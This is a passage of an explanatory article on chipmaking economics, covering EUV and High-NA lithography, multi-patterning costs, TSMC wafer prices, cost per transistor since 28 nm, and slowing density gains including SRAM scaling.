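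*China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, October 2026) listed bigger dies, lower yields and longer manufacturing times as drawbacks of this approach, and cited experts who doubted that further progress would be economical. China is also trying to replace the imported immersion machines. According to TrendForce, SMIC has tested a Chinese-made one for 7 nm-class chips, and people familiar with it said that pushing it to 5 nm would cut yields significantly. In July 2026, HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* reported that such machines were moving beyond prototypes.

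Multi-patterning can cost less than EUV. SemiWiki has argued that two immersion exposures cost much less than one EUV exposure and use half the energy, and that even four use slightly less energy than one EUV exposure. SMIC's costs probably come less from the exposures than from other expenses, such as cut masks, extra etching and failed wafers.

### How EUV works

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, a fourteenth of 193 nm. No ordinary lamp or laser produces enough of it, so the machine generates it from a plasma. A generator fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber. A laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger pulse turns it into a plasma hot enough to give off EUV light.

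Glass absorbs EUV, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses, and the mask is a mirror too. Air also absorbs it, so the light has to travel through a vacuum. Even metals reflect very little EUV when it strikes them head-on. The mirrors therefore have dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Each pair of layers is about 7 nm thick, or half the wavelength of the light. Every boundary reflects a little light, and at that spacing the reflections add up.

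Each mirror still absorbs about 30% of the light. After ten mirrors and a mask, only about 2% (0.7¹¹) remains. The source therefore has to be extremely powerful to expose wafers quickly, and insufficient power delayed EUV for years. Researchers in Japan printed the first EUV patterns in the mid-1980s. Patel and Koch report that one of ASML's development machines reached only 15% of its target power when it first shipped, and that a later production model reached 50%. At those levels, quadruple patterning with immersion machines was cheaper than EUV. TSMC's first process with EUV, a version of its 7 nm node, went into volume production in 2019, and Ahmad and Wagner note that Huawei was the only customer for that process.

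### Random variation

The short wavelength also causes a shortage of photons. Each EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a photon at 193 nm, so the same dose of energy contains only a fourteenth as many photons. At a typical dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 20 EUV photons arrive on each square nanometre, compared with about 290 at 193 nm.

Photons arrive at random, so if a patch of resist absorbs N photons on average, the actual number typically varies by about √N. About 180 photons land on a patch 3 nm across. If the resist absorbs a fifth of them, that makes 36, give or take 6, so neighbouring patches can easily differ by 17%. The chemistry adds more randomness. Each absorbed photon frees electrons that wander a few nanometres before they trigger a reaction, and the molecules they react with are scattered unevenly through the resist.

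As a result, the edges of lines come out rough, and now and then a hole fails to open or two lines merge. A wafer can have over a trillion holes, so a failure rate of one in a billion would still leave more than a thousand defects.

Quadrupling the number of photons only halves the relative variation, and the exposure takes up to four times as long. In *High-NA Hard Sell*, Chen discusses a layer of holes 36 nm apart that would need a dose above 100 millijoules per square centimetre if printed in a single EUV exposure. Splitting the holes between two masks gives a sharper image at a lower dose, so chipmakers have gone back to multi-patterning even with EUV, well before reaching the limit in the resolution formula. Random noise is also bringing single-exposure EUV gate patterning close to fundamental limits, according to IBM Research's *IBM demonstrates High NA EUV process capability*.

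### High-NA EUV

ASML kept the wavelength at 13.5 nm and raised the numerical aperture (NA) from 0.33 to 0.55. This lets the optics catch more of the beams from the mask, which makes the image sharper and its details finer. For holes and pillars at a 29 nm pitch, imec found that High-NA reduced local variation in size by 18 to 42% and the dose needed by about 60%, so it also eases the photon problem.

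High-NA machines have printed lines at a pitch of 16 nm in resist. Turning the printed pattern into metal wires is harder, and imec's finest wires have a pitch of 18 to 20 nm. That is still fine enough for the critical wiring in the A14 and A10 generations, where ordinary EUV would need three or four masks.

The higher NA makes focusing harder. Depth of focus, the range of heights over which the image stays sharp, is proportional to λ/NA², so raising NA from 0.33 to 0.55 shrinks it by a factor of 2.8. The resist has to be thin enough to fit within this range, and a thin layer of ordinary resist may not survive the etching that follows. Resists containing metal oxides withstand etching better, and most of the High-NA results that Patel and Koch reviewed used them.

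High-NA also halves the exposure field. An EUV mask is a mirror, so the incoming and outgoing cones of light share the space in front of it and would overlap at a higher NA. ASML avoided this by shrinking the pattern eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other. A standard 6-inch mask holds a pattern of up to 104 by 132 mm. Ordinary EUV optics shrink that to a field of 26 by 33 mm, while High-NA optics shrink it to 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 mm².

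Phone and laptop chips fit easily in a single High-NA exposure. TNW's *TSMC backs ASML’s plan for bigger masks* gives the size of the data-centre processors designed by Nvidia and Google as about 800 mm², so each would need two exposures stitched together. Patel and Koch report that Intel aligned High-NA patterns to ordinary EUV ones within 0.6 nm, and that Intel and ASML consider this good enough to stitch without a penalty. Patel and Koch doubt that every customer will accept a seam through the middle of a chip, and expect at least some restrictions on what designers can put there.

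A bigger mask would remove the seam. ASML and TSMC are leading an effort to double the mask to 6 by 12 inches. ASML (2026) expects a pilot line by 2031 and machines ready for production by 2033. TNW quotes ASML's technology chief as saying productivity would rise by 40%. The change is slow because mask writers, cleaning and inspection tools, and factory handling equipment have all used the 6-inch size since the 1980s.

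### Intel's early start

In July 2026, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was using High-NA in high-volume production. Intel prints certain layers of some of its Panther Lake laptop processors this way, with yields that match ordinary EUV. Its 18A process doesn't need High-NA, and Intel has approved the same layers for both kinds of machine. Cutress explains this as practice for a later process, 14A, which will make more use of High-NA. For now, Intel can fall back on ordinary EUV if something goes wrong.

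By September, Intel had processed more than a million wafers on high-NA EUV machines, according to ASML (2026). This total includes wafers used for machine tests and research as well as products. *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the latest model processed 135 wafers an hour in acceptance tests. The total is less impressive than it sounds, because one machine running at that rate without a break would process a million wafers in about ten months.

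Reliability was also still short of production standards. The machines were available 84% of the time in July, and ASML aimed for 90% by the end of the year and eventually 93%. Ten were running at four customers, with three more on the way.

### Is High-NA worth the price?

Cutress puts the price of a High-NA machine at about $380 million, roughly two to three times that of an ordinary EUV machine. The higher price pays off only if one exposure replaces enough of the cheaper ones. The best public figures come from IBM, which has an interest in the technology but makes no commercial processors in its own factories. Patel and Koch report IBM's finding that one High-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as one ordinary EUV exposure. Counting exposures alone gives a simple comparison:

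| Ordinary EUV exposures replaced | Their cost relative to one High-NA exposure |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 |

High-NA is therefore cheaper only when it replaces three or more exposures. IBM estimates that a complete four-mask process costs 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as the High-NA version. This estimate is somewhat more favourable to High-NA, probably because it includes the etching and other steps between exposures.

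In an earlier SemiAnalysis model, High-NA was significantly more expensive than double patterning, even for 1.4 nm-class processes. *Semianalysis upholds its high-NA EUV cost-effectiveness analysis* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that, in this model, the finest layers need such high doses that the machine slows down, and High-NA does not become cost-effective until at least 2030. This is compatible with imec's finding of a 60% lower dose, because imec compared the two machines on the same 29 nm pattern, while the model concerned the finer patterns High-NA is meant for.

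ASML and Intel object that such estimates leave out the value of a simpler process. With fewer steps, there are fewer defects and wafers are finished sooner. Mark Phillips, who runs Intel's lithography hardware, argues in *High-NA EUV lithography is more cost-effective than low-NA EUV double patterning* that the machines pay for themselves if a company plans its process around them from the start. Intel's case is strongest for the metal layer that took three exposures and over 40 steps, since one High-NA exposure replaced all three. But Patel and Koch count only about three of the roughly 100 layers in Intel's 14A process that would become cheaper, and Intel has said it could make 14A without High-NA.

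TSMC decided to wait before adopting ASML's latest machines. In April 2026, Kevin Zhang, one of its senior executives, called them "very, very expensive" and said that TSMC was still getting gains from its existing EUV machines, King and Wu reported in *TSMC says ASML’s latest chipmaking gear is too pricey to use*. According to TrendForce, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, later said that the delay was purely about cost and that the company had already bought some of the machines for research.

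Hutcheson (2026), in *The New Intel Trinity*, doubts this explanation because double patterning takes two ordinary machines at about $200 million each, so it costs about the same. He suspects the halved field is the real obstacle, because TSMC's biggest AI customers want full-size dies.

The equipment comparison is too simple, though, because a High-NA machine has to expose twice as many fields on every wafer, and IBM's ratio of 2.5 suggests that the extra cost goes beyond the purchase price. TSMC's later plans are also evidence against field size being the deciding factor. In September 2026, TSMC said it would use High-NA in volume production from 2030 with the current masks, three years before larger masks are due. It could start with phone chips, or with layers of AI chips that it can stitch.

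Memory makers may adopt High-NA sooner. Euronext carried a report that SK Hynix aims to use it in memory production in 2028, and TNW gives the same year for Samsung. Memory dies are small enough to fit High-NA's smaller exposure field, and imec has shown that one High-NA exposure can replace at least three ordinary ones on an important memory layer. Memory makers have little room to overspend, so these plans are some evidence that High-NA can pay for itself on some layers.

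### What could come after High-NA

ASML is studying "hyper-NA" EUV, with an NA of about 0.75. At k₁ = 0.3, the formula gives a half-pitch of 5.4 nm, compared with 7.4 nm for High-NA. The depth of focus would be nearly half that of High-NA. imec's roadmap has a wire pitch of 16.7 nm at A3, which is at the limit of what High-NA can print in one exposure, so chipmakers would need either hyper-NA or double patterning with High-NA to print much finer wires. Patel and Koch say that ASML wants to build all its EUV machines on a common platform, which would make hyper-NA cheaper to develop. Hyper-NA is still only a plan, and no wafers have been printed with it.

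Chinese researchers are working on a different way to make ordinary EUV light. Their source heats the tin with an electric discharge, while ASML's uses only lasers. TechPowerUp describes the approach as potentially simpler and more efficient. It wouldn't improve resolution, because the wavelength is the same, but it could help China build its own EUV machines. Those machines would also need nearly perfect mirrors and stages that position wafers to within a nanometre.

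Substrate, an American startup, proposes replacing EUV with X-rays from a particle accelerator. It has published images of features about 12 nm across and says their size varies by only 0.25 nm over a whole wafer. SemiAnalysis points out that this is much better than the 0.7 nm of ASML's current EUV machine, and smaller than measuring instruments can normally detect. The company says its machines would make leading-edge wafers 50% cheaper, but SemiAnalysis's model of a 5 nm-class process gave a saving of 25% even on the most favourable assumptions. X-ray photons also carry more energy than EUV photons, so the same dose would contain fewer of them and the random variation could be worse.

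## Are transistors still getting cheaper?

Each new generation adds manufacturing steps and needs more expensive machines, so a wafer costs more to process. Transistors get cheaper only if density rises faster than the cost of the wafer. The full relation is

cost per transistor = wafer cost / (density × usable area × yield)

where usable area is the part of the round wafer that holds whole dies.

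Nvidia's B200, an AI processor announced in 2024, shows how much the last two terms matter. It has two dies with 104 billion transistors each, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates that each die measures about 800 mm², the wafer costs $17,000 and the yield is most likely 60%. Roughly 64 dies fit on a 300 mm wafer, so about 38 work at that yield. Each working die costs about $450, or $4.30 per billion transistors. With no defects and no waste at the wafer's edge, the cost per billion would be $1.85. A new process can therefore raise the cost per transistor just because its yield starts out lower.

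### From 3 nm to 2 nm

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* reports that TSMC's 2 nm process has 15% higher transistor density than its 3 nm process. At equal yields, the cost per transistor falls only if the wafer price rises by less than 15%.

TSMC doesn't publish wafer prices. Most reports put a 2 nm wafer at about $30,000, but they disagree on 3 nm. TrendForce cites one report of about $20,000 and another, from supply-chain sources, of $25,000 to $27,000. In *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, Sims cites a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times that 2 nm wafers cost 66% more than 3 nm ones. If a 2 nm wafer costs $30,000, that implies about $18,000 for 3 nm.

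TSMC publishes its revenue from each node, which makes it possible to check wafer prices. Epoch AI lists TSMC's quarterly 3 nm revenue for 2025 alongside SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers it shipped. Dividing the revenue by the number of wafers gives $21,000 to $23,000 a wafer.

| Price of a 3 nm wafer | Rise to $30,000 | Change in cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|
| $18,000 | 67% | +45% |
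| $20,000 | 50% | +30% |
| $21,000–23,000 | 30–43% | +13% to +24% |
| $25,000–27,000 | 11–20% | −3% to +4% |

The third row is probably the best guide, although the wafer counts behind it are estimates too, and big customers negotiate their own prices. Even so, a 2 nm transistor is cheaper than a 3 nm one only at the highest reported 3 nm price, and then only by 3%.

SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC's 3 nm process was about 56% denser than its 5 nm process and cost about 35% more, which made transistors roughly 15% cheaper. It called this the weakest improvement from a major process in over 50 years. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* gives a rumoured price of $45,000 for an A16 wafer, 50% more than for 2 nm. At that price, each A16 transistor would cost nearly 40% more than a 2 nm one, because A16 is only 8–10% denser.

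The analyst Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, also estimates that transistors are getting more expensive. In this model of large AI chips, a billion transistors cost about $5.40 to make at 5 nm and will cost about $11 at A16. The prices and densities above imply a smaller rise, to around $7. The difference may arise because the model also allows for yields on very large dies and for the density that AI chips actually achieve. Bajarin is more confident that the cost is rising than about the exact figure.

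### What a wafer costs TSMC

A customer's cost per transistor includes TSMC's profit, which has been growing. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, up 6.9 points in a year (黃, 2026, *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*). Production therefore took about $34 of every $100 in sales, compared with $40 a year earlier. A price rise of about 20% would explain that change if production costs had stayed the same, but exchange rates, fuller factories and a different product mix could also account for some of it.

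Production costs are rising as well. TSMC's margin fell by 1.3 points from the previous quarter, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes this to larger shipments of 2 nm chips, which made up 8% of wafer revenue. If 2 nm chips caused the whole drop, their margin was only about 51%, and a $30,000 wafer cost TSMC nearly $15,000 to make. The margin should improve as production grows and yields rise.

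Most of the increase probably comes from the cost of the factory. Bajarin estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at 5 nm and costs $28 billion to $30 billion at 2 nm and A16. Spread over five years at full output, that is about $5,300 a wafer at 5 nm and $9,700 at 2 nm, or 1.8 times as much. Transistor density rose by about the same factor over those two steps (1.56 × 1.15), so the factory cost per transistor barely changed.

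This spreading of costs also explains why older processes can become cheap. Once a factory has paid for its machines, it can keep running them for little more than the cost of labour, materials and upkeep. TechInsights' *Most Wafer Production Costs Fell in 2024* covers hundreds of processes, most of them well behind the leading edge, at many companies.

Customers don't necessarily get the benefit. Tanj, in *Do wafer costs decline as a node matures?*, a SemiWiki forum thread, recalls Intel arguing that new nodes look expensive only because buyers pay a premium at first. That premium should shrink as a node ages, but TrendForce relayed a report that TSMC was raising prices in 2026 even on 7 nm, a process from 2018.

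TSMC's planned price increases for 2027 reflect both cost and demand. *TSMC, 내년 반도체 생산가격 최대 10% 올린다* (박, 2026) attributes increases of up to 10% to more expensive materials and machines and the cost of factories in America, Japan and Germany. TSMC told the outlet that it sets prices for the long term, not by short-term market conditions. But *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reports a further premium of 10–15% for customers who want more capacity for high-performance chips than they originally ordered. Higher costs don't easily explain this premium, since the extra wafers take the same steps to make.

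Shortages are raising prices for old processes too. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that foundry prices will rise by 5–20% in 2027. TrendForce expects the sharpest increases for 8-inch wafers, which factories mostly use for older kinds of chip, so smaller transistors can't be the reason for those increases.

### Did costs stop falling at 28 nm?

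The claim that transistors stopped getting cheaper is more than a decade old. At the 2023 IEDM conference, Google's Milind Shah showed a chart of the cost of 100 million gates relative to 28 nm, which TSMC put into mass production around 2012. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes the line as flat or even rising after 28 nm. Shah concluded that cost scaling "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen-over-gen". Before that, a new generation typically cut the cost of a transistor to about 70% of its previous level.

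Or-Bach, who runs a company that develops stacked chips, had made the same claim in 2014 and took Shah's chart as confirmation. He has a commercial interest in alternatives to shrinking, but chip designers were also complaining at the time. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2020) lists Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom among them. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20 nm generation and kept making graphics processors at 28 nm for five years. A Samsung marketing director also said cost per transistor had risen at 14 nm.

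Intel told its investors the opposite. In 2015 it published its costs for six steps, setting each quantity to 1 at the 130 nm node. Flamm read these values off Intel's chart:

| Node | Year | Cost per mm² | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2002 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 nm | 2004 | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 65 nm | 2006 | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 45 nm | 2008 | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
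| 32 nm | 2010 | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

By these figures, the decline in cost sped up at 14 nm, when Intel's rivals were reporting that it had stopped. Flamm doubts the data because area per transistor falls by exactly 38% at each of the first five steps, and real factories are unlikely to be so regular. He suspects that Intel worked from a long-run trend instead of averaging measurements of its actual chips.

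The annual fall in cost also depends on the time between generations. In the table, cost per transistor fell by 39% from 22 to 14 nm. Over two years, that is 22% a year. Intel's next generation took about five years, and the same drop over that time would be only 9% a year.

Comparing whole chips gives a rough test of the 28 nm claim. Nvidia's GM200, a large 28 nm graphics processor from 2015, had 8 billion transistors on 601 mm², or about 13 million per mm². A B200 die has ten times that density. At $17,000 for a B200 wafer, the price per transistor would be unchanged only if a 28 nm wafer had cost about $1,700. HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* reports only that wafers cost under $5,000 ten years ago. If a 28 nm wafer cost $3,000, the price per transistor has since fallen by about 40%. That is about 13% per generation, compared with 30% in the past, and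 is close to SemiAnalysis's figure for the step from 5 to 3 nm.

So the decline slowed sharply between 28 nm and 3 nm, but "stalled" is probably too strong a word. US consumer prices also rose by about a third from 2012 to 2023, so a transistor whose dollar price stayed flat became about a quarter cheaper after inflation.

### Chip prices adjusted for quality

Buyers care about what a chip can do as well as how many transistors it has. Economists try to account for this with quality-adjusted price indexes. They can follow the price of an identical chip over time. They can also use the hedonic method, in which they estimate from data on many chips how much buyers pay for each feature, such as clock speed or number of cores, and then calculate how the price of a fixed set of features has changed.

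Flamm calculates that the cost per transistor should halve at each new node if density doubles and a square millimetre of processed silicon costs the same as before. That would be a fall of 21% a year with a new node every three years, as was usual until the mid-1990s, and almost 30% a year with one every two years. Competition should make chipmakers pass those savings on to buyers.

The assumption that cost per area stays constant held for decades because wafers got bigger. Processing got more expensive with each node, but the industry periodically moved to a larger wafer and spread the cost over more area. The last move, to 300 mm, came around 2002. Intel expected 450 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area of 300 mm wafers, at the 22 nm node, but the industry never adopted them.

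Memory is a good test of whether transistors are still getting cheaper, because the products are standardised and sell in huge numbers. The decline in memory prices slowed sharply after 2011. From 2005 to 2011, five price indexes from the central banks of Korea and Japan fell by 27–38% a year. From 2011 to 2016, four of them fell by only 1–14% a year and the other rose by about 2% a year. But by then three companies made nearly all main-memory chips, so weaker competition could have kept prices up even if costs were still falling.

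The evidence on Intel's processors is more disputed. One study found that their quality-adjusted prices kept falling as fast as ever, but Flamm built his own index from detailed chip specifications and found a marked slowdown. He concluded that the other study's statistical model probably left out features that affect a chip's price. If newer chips have less of an omitted feature, some of their lower price reflects lower quality, and the model overstates the fall in quality-adjusted prices.

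Flamm found that the scores of Intel desktop processors on standard integer benchmarks rose by 58% a year from 1995 to 2000 but by only 17% a year from 2005 to 2016. Even if the price per chip had stayed the same, the price of a given amount of computing would therefore have fallen more slowly in the later period.

Much of the disagreement about transistor costs comes from comparing different things:

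| Measure | What it covers | Record after 28 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Factory cost per transistor | Machines, materials and labour | Intel reported a continued fall to 14 nm |
| Wafer price per transistor | Factory cost plus the foundry's profit | A slower fall to 3 nm, then probably a rise |
| Full cost per transistor | Wafer price plus design and masks | Depends heavily on how many chips a company sells |
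| Quality-adjusted price | What buyers pay for a given set of features | A slower fall in most indexes |

Flamm uses the third measure to reconcile two charts from 2015. GlobalFoundries' chart showed only the foundry's own processing costs. The other chart, which showed cost per gate rising after 28 nm, probably included customers' spending on design and masks.

### What a new generation costs

Design is a fixed cost, so it matters most to companies that sell few chips. Flamm cites estimates from the research firm Gartner that an advanced system chip cost less than $30 million to design at 90 nm, $170 million at 28 nm and $270 million at 14 nm. If moving from 28 to 14 nm cut the cost of a die from $20 to $15, a company would have to sell 20 million chips to recover the extra $100 million in design costs. A big phone maker can do that easily, but most chip companies can't.

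The largest projects cost far more. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's chief executive said the company spent over $10 billion on its modern GPU architectures and designs. That would be more than $2,000 per chip if spread over the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips that Epoch AI's model assumes.

Factories are even more expensive. Rock's law, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a leading-edge chip factory doubles every four years. Recent growth has been slower. Bajarin puts the cost at $16 billion when 5 nm production began in 2020 and about $29 billion when 2 nm production began in late 2025, which is a doubling every six or seven years. Under Rock's law, the cost would have risen to over $40 billion.

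Growth in the price of individual machines has slowed similarly. By Moore's figures, the price doubled about every three years between 1968 and the late 1990s. The price of today's High-NA machines implies a doubling roughly every six years since then. But Bajarin says that chipmakers reused 60–70% of their equipment at the last major transition, and that this share is falling sharply as they adopt gate-all-around transistors and backside power.

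Few companies can pay for the factories and research that a new node requires. About two dozen could make chips at the 130 nm node, which was the leading edge around 2001. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete at the leading edge. A company that sells fewer wafers has to recover more of its factory and research costs from each one, so it either charges more or earns less and has less to spend on the next node.

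Consolidation weakens the pressure to pass savings on to customers. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm families face no competition from Intel's foundry business and little from Samsung's. Elon Musk's planned Terafab factory might have become a fourth competitor, but TSMC said in October 2026 that it was discussing using the factory's capacity and would insist on running the factory itself (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). Consolidation also makes costs harder to study. In slides for a 2017 talk, Flamm noted that private data on chip prices were getting worse, probably because there were fewer companies.

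### Eighteen times as many researchers

Research has had to grow as well. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated that keeping up the doubling of transistor counts took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. They defined research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

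The growth rate in the top line is about 35% a year, compounded continuously, which is a doubling every two years. For the bottom line, Bloom and his co-authors added up the research spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers and divided it by the wages of highly skilled workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, so it also reflects spending on laboratories and equipment. That number rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same, so productivity fell by a factor of 18. The industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep the same pace.

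One weakness is that chip companies spend their research budgets on designing new products and writing software as well as on shrinking transistors. If the share spent on this other work grew over time, the effort devoted to shrinking rose by less than 18 times. Competing companies also repeat one another's work, and the method counts all of it.

A deeper objection is that output should be measured by the number of transistors added, not by percentage growth. Percentage growth is the better measure for this purpose, because Moore's law is about doublings and a company planning its next node needs to know how much another doubling will cost. The choice does change the result. Doubling the Intel 4004's transistor count meant adding 2,300 transistors, while doubling that of Apple's A14 means adding 11.8 billion, so productivity measured by transistors added per researcher has risen enormously.

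It is also possible that research grew because a larger market gave companies more money to hire researchers, and not because the problems became harder. But if the problems had stayed equally hard, 18 times the effort should have sped up progress, unless most of it was duplicated or went to other things. The estimate may even be too low for recent years, since it assumes steady growth up to 2014 and Intel's next node took five years instead of two.

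### Why AI companies keep paying

Rising costs stop a new node only if customers decide it isn't worth the price. The wafer is a small part of what an AI chip costs. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the logic dies at less than 15% of the B200's production cost. It estimates Nvidia's margin on the chip at about 80%, which implies a selling price of around $32,000. If the wafer cost 50% more, the chip's two logic dies would cost about $450 more, or 1.4% of that price. In return, A16 can cut power use by 15–20%, which lets a buyer with a fixed supply of electricity do more computing.

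The calculation is different for a phone. At a 90% yield, a 100 mm² chip costs about $35 from a $20,000 wafer and $52 from a $30,000 wafer. The extra $17 might be acceptable in an expensive phone, but it would be a serious problem in one that sells for $150.

TSMC's customers are already choosing different processes. Its November 2026 roadmap has A16 entering mass production around the end of the year, but only AI companies want it, according to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026). Nvidia is reportedly the first customer, and Apple, which usually gets TSMC's newest process first, is rumoured to be skipping it. TSMC expects most of its customers to stay with versions of the 2 nm process until A14 arrives in 2028. The last of those versions can reuse existing designs, which saves customers the cost of a redesign.

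Bajarin argues that without AI, rising costs would have held back the leading edge much more. TSMC's spending and revenue fit that view. It plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, has nearly 25 construction projects under way, and earned 68% of its third-quarter revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips. ASML (2026) plans to expand its capacity to make ordinary EUV machines by 30% in 2027, and cites AI investment as a reason for the demand.

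AI companies still shared the cost of leading-edge production with other chip buyers in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production for their AI chips that year. Phones, laptops and ordinary servers took most of the rest, and their makers are more sensitive to price. AI companies could buy a much larger share, but they would then have to cover more of the cost of each new node, and their funding is uncertain. In the week of TSMC's October results, the shares and bonds of CoreWeave, a cloud company and big Nvidia customer, fell sharply as investors worried about the returns on AI spending, according to 张 in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*.

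## How much has density grown since 5 nanometres?

TSMC's 2 nm process, which entered volume production in late 2025, fits roughly 1.9 times as many logic transistors into a square millimetre as its 5 nm process did in 2020. Density had doubled every 2.5 years on average from 1971 to 2020. At that pace, density would have grown almost fivefold between 2020 and late 2025.

The table lists the main steps since 5 nm. N5, N3 and N2 are TSMC's 5, 3 and 2 nm processes. N3E is a cheaper revision of N3, and N2P is an improved N2. A designer can take the gain in speed or the saving in power, but not both in full.

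| Process | Volume production | Compared with | Density | Extra speed, or power saved | SRAM (million bits per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N3 | Late 2022 | N5 | 1.7× (logic) | 10–15%, or 25–30% | 33.6 |
| TSMC N3E | 2023 | N5 | 1.6× (logic), 1.3× (mixed chip) | 18%, or 34% | 31.8 |
| TSMC N2 | Late 2025 | N3E | 1.15× (mixed chip) | 15%, or 30% | 38.1 |
| TSMC A16 | 2026–27 (planned) | N2P | 1.08–1.10× (mixed chip) | 8–10%, or 15–20% | – |
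| TSMC A14 | 2028 (planned) | N2 | 1.23× (logic), 1.2× (mixed chip) | 10–15%, or 25–30% | 48 |
| Intel 18A | 2025 | Intel 3 | 1.3× | 18–25%, or 36% | 38.1 |
| Intel 14A | 2027–28 (planned) | 18A | 1.3× | 15–20% more performance per watt | – |
| Samsung 3 nm | 2022 | Samsung 5 nm | 1.19× | 23%, or 45% | – |
| Samsung 2 nm | 2025 | Samsung 3 nm | 1.05× | 12%, or 25% | – |

Few of these numbers are independent measurements. The rows marked "planned" are company targets. The density, speed and power figures in the other rows are the manufacturers' own claims, usually for a sample design they chose. Van Gerven (2025), in *Intel publishes 18A PPA improvements*, warned that nobody could properly assess Intel's numbers until chips came out.

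The SRAM figures for the newest processes have better support. TSMC measured 37.4 million bits per mm² on a 2 nm test chip, according to the VLSI Symposium, and *A 37.8 Mb/mm² SRAM in Intel 18A Technology* describes a working Intel memory of almost the same density. In *IEDM 2022* (2022), WikiChip Fuse estimated the two N3 figures from TSMC's published cell sizes.

### The doubling time since 2020

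TSMC bases its "mixed chip" figures on a chip that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). Analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying signals, hardly shrink at all, so a mixed chip gains less density than its logic does. WikiChip Fuse applies the 1.6× and 1.7× gains at 3 nm to whole chips, but AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* lists about 1.3× for TSMC's mix, so the higher figures must be for logic.

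For N2, TSMC's conference abstract gives only the mixed figure of 1.15×. If SRAM became 12% denser and the analogue circuits barely changed, the logic must have become about 1.2 times as dense. That is enough to work out a doubling time, counting from April 2020 and assuming that A14 starts in mid-2028:

| | N5 to N2 | N5 to A14 (if TSMC meets its target) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 1.6 × 1.2 = 1.9×, or a doubling every 6 years | 2.4×, or a doubling every 6.6 years |
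| Mixed chip | 1.3 × 1.15 = 1.5×, or a doubling every 9.7 years | 1.8×, or a doubling every 9.7 years |

Apple's A17 Pro, a 3 nm phone chip from 2023, has 19 billion transistors on about 104 mm², or 183 million per mm². The A14 phone chip of 2020 had 134 million per mm². Density therefore rose 37% in three years, which is equivalent to doubling every 6.6 years, compared with every 2.5 years for finished chips from 1971 to 2020.

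Intel's targets imply much the same pace, since a gain of 1.3× every two to three years doubles density in five to eight years. Samsung is well behind, because its two steps combine for a density gain of only 1.25× over about five years.

### Why SRAM nearly stopped shrinking

SRAM used to shrink about as fast as logic. Intel's densest SRAM cell shrank 37%, from 0.0499 square micrometres (µm²) at its 14 nm node to 0.0312 µm² at 10 nm, according to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018*. TSMC's cell shrank only 5%, from 0.021 µm² at N5 to 0.0199 µm² at N3. N3E went back to 0.021 µm², so most 3 nm chips have SRAM cells no smaller than N5's.

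An SRAM cell stores a bit in a loop of two inverters, each holding the other's input steady. The inverters use four transistors, and two more connect the loop to the wires that read and write it. The cell must keep its bit when it is read but let it change when it is written, so the strengths of the six transistors have to stay in balance. This is harder with smaller transistors because they differ more from one another by chance. A 64-megabyte cache has over 500 million cells, so even a failure rate of one in a million would leave more than 500 bad ones.

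Designers also had fewer ways left to shrink SRAM. Much of the recent gain in logic density came from removing fins and wiring tracks from standard cells, but the densest SRAM cells in Intel's 10 nm process already had only one fin per transistor, so no more could be removed.

The published sizes show where the 3 nm gain went. A standard SRAM cell is two gate pitches long. James, in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, reports that N3's gate pitch is 6 nm shorter than N5's, which makes it 45 nm instead of 51. If the memory uses the same gate pitch as the logic, dividing the cell's area by its length gives its width:

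- N5: 21,000 nm² / (2 × 51 nm) = 206 nm
- N3: 19,900 nm² / (2 × 45 nm) = 221 nm

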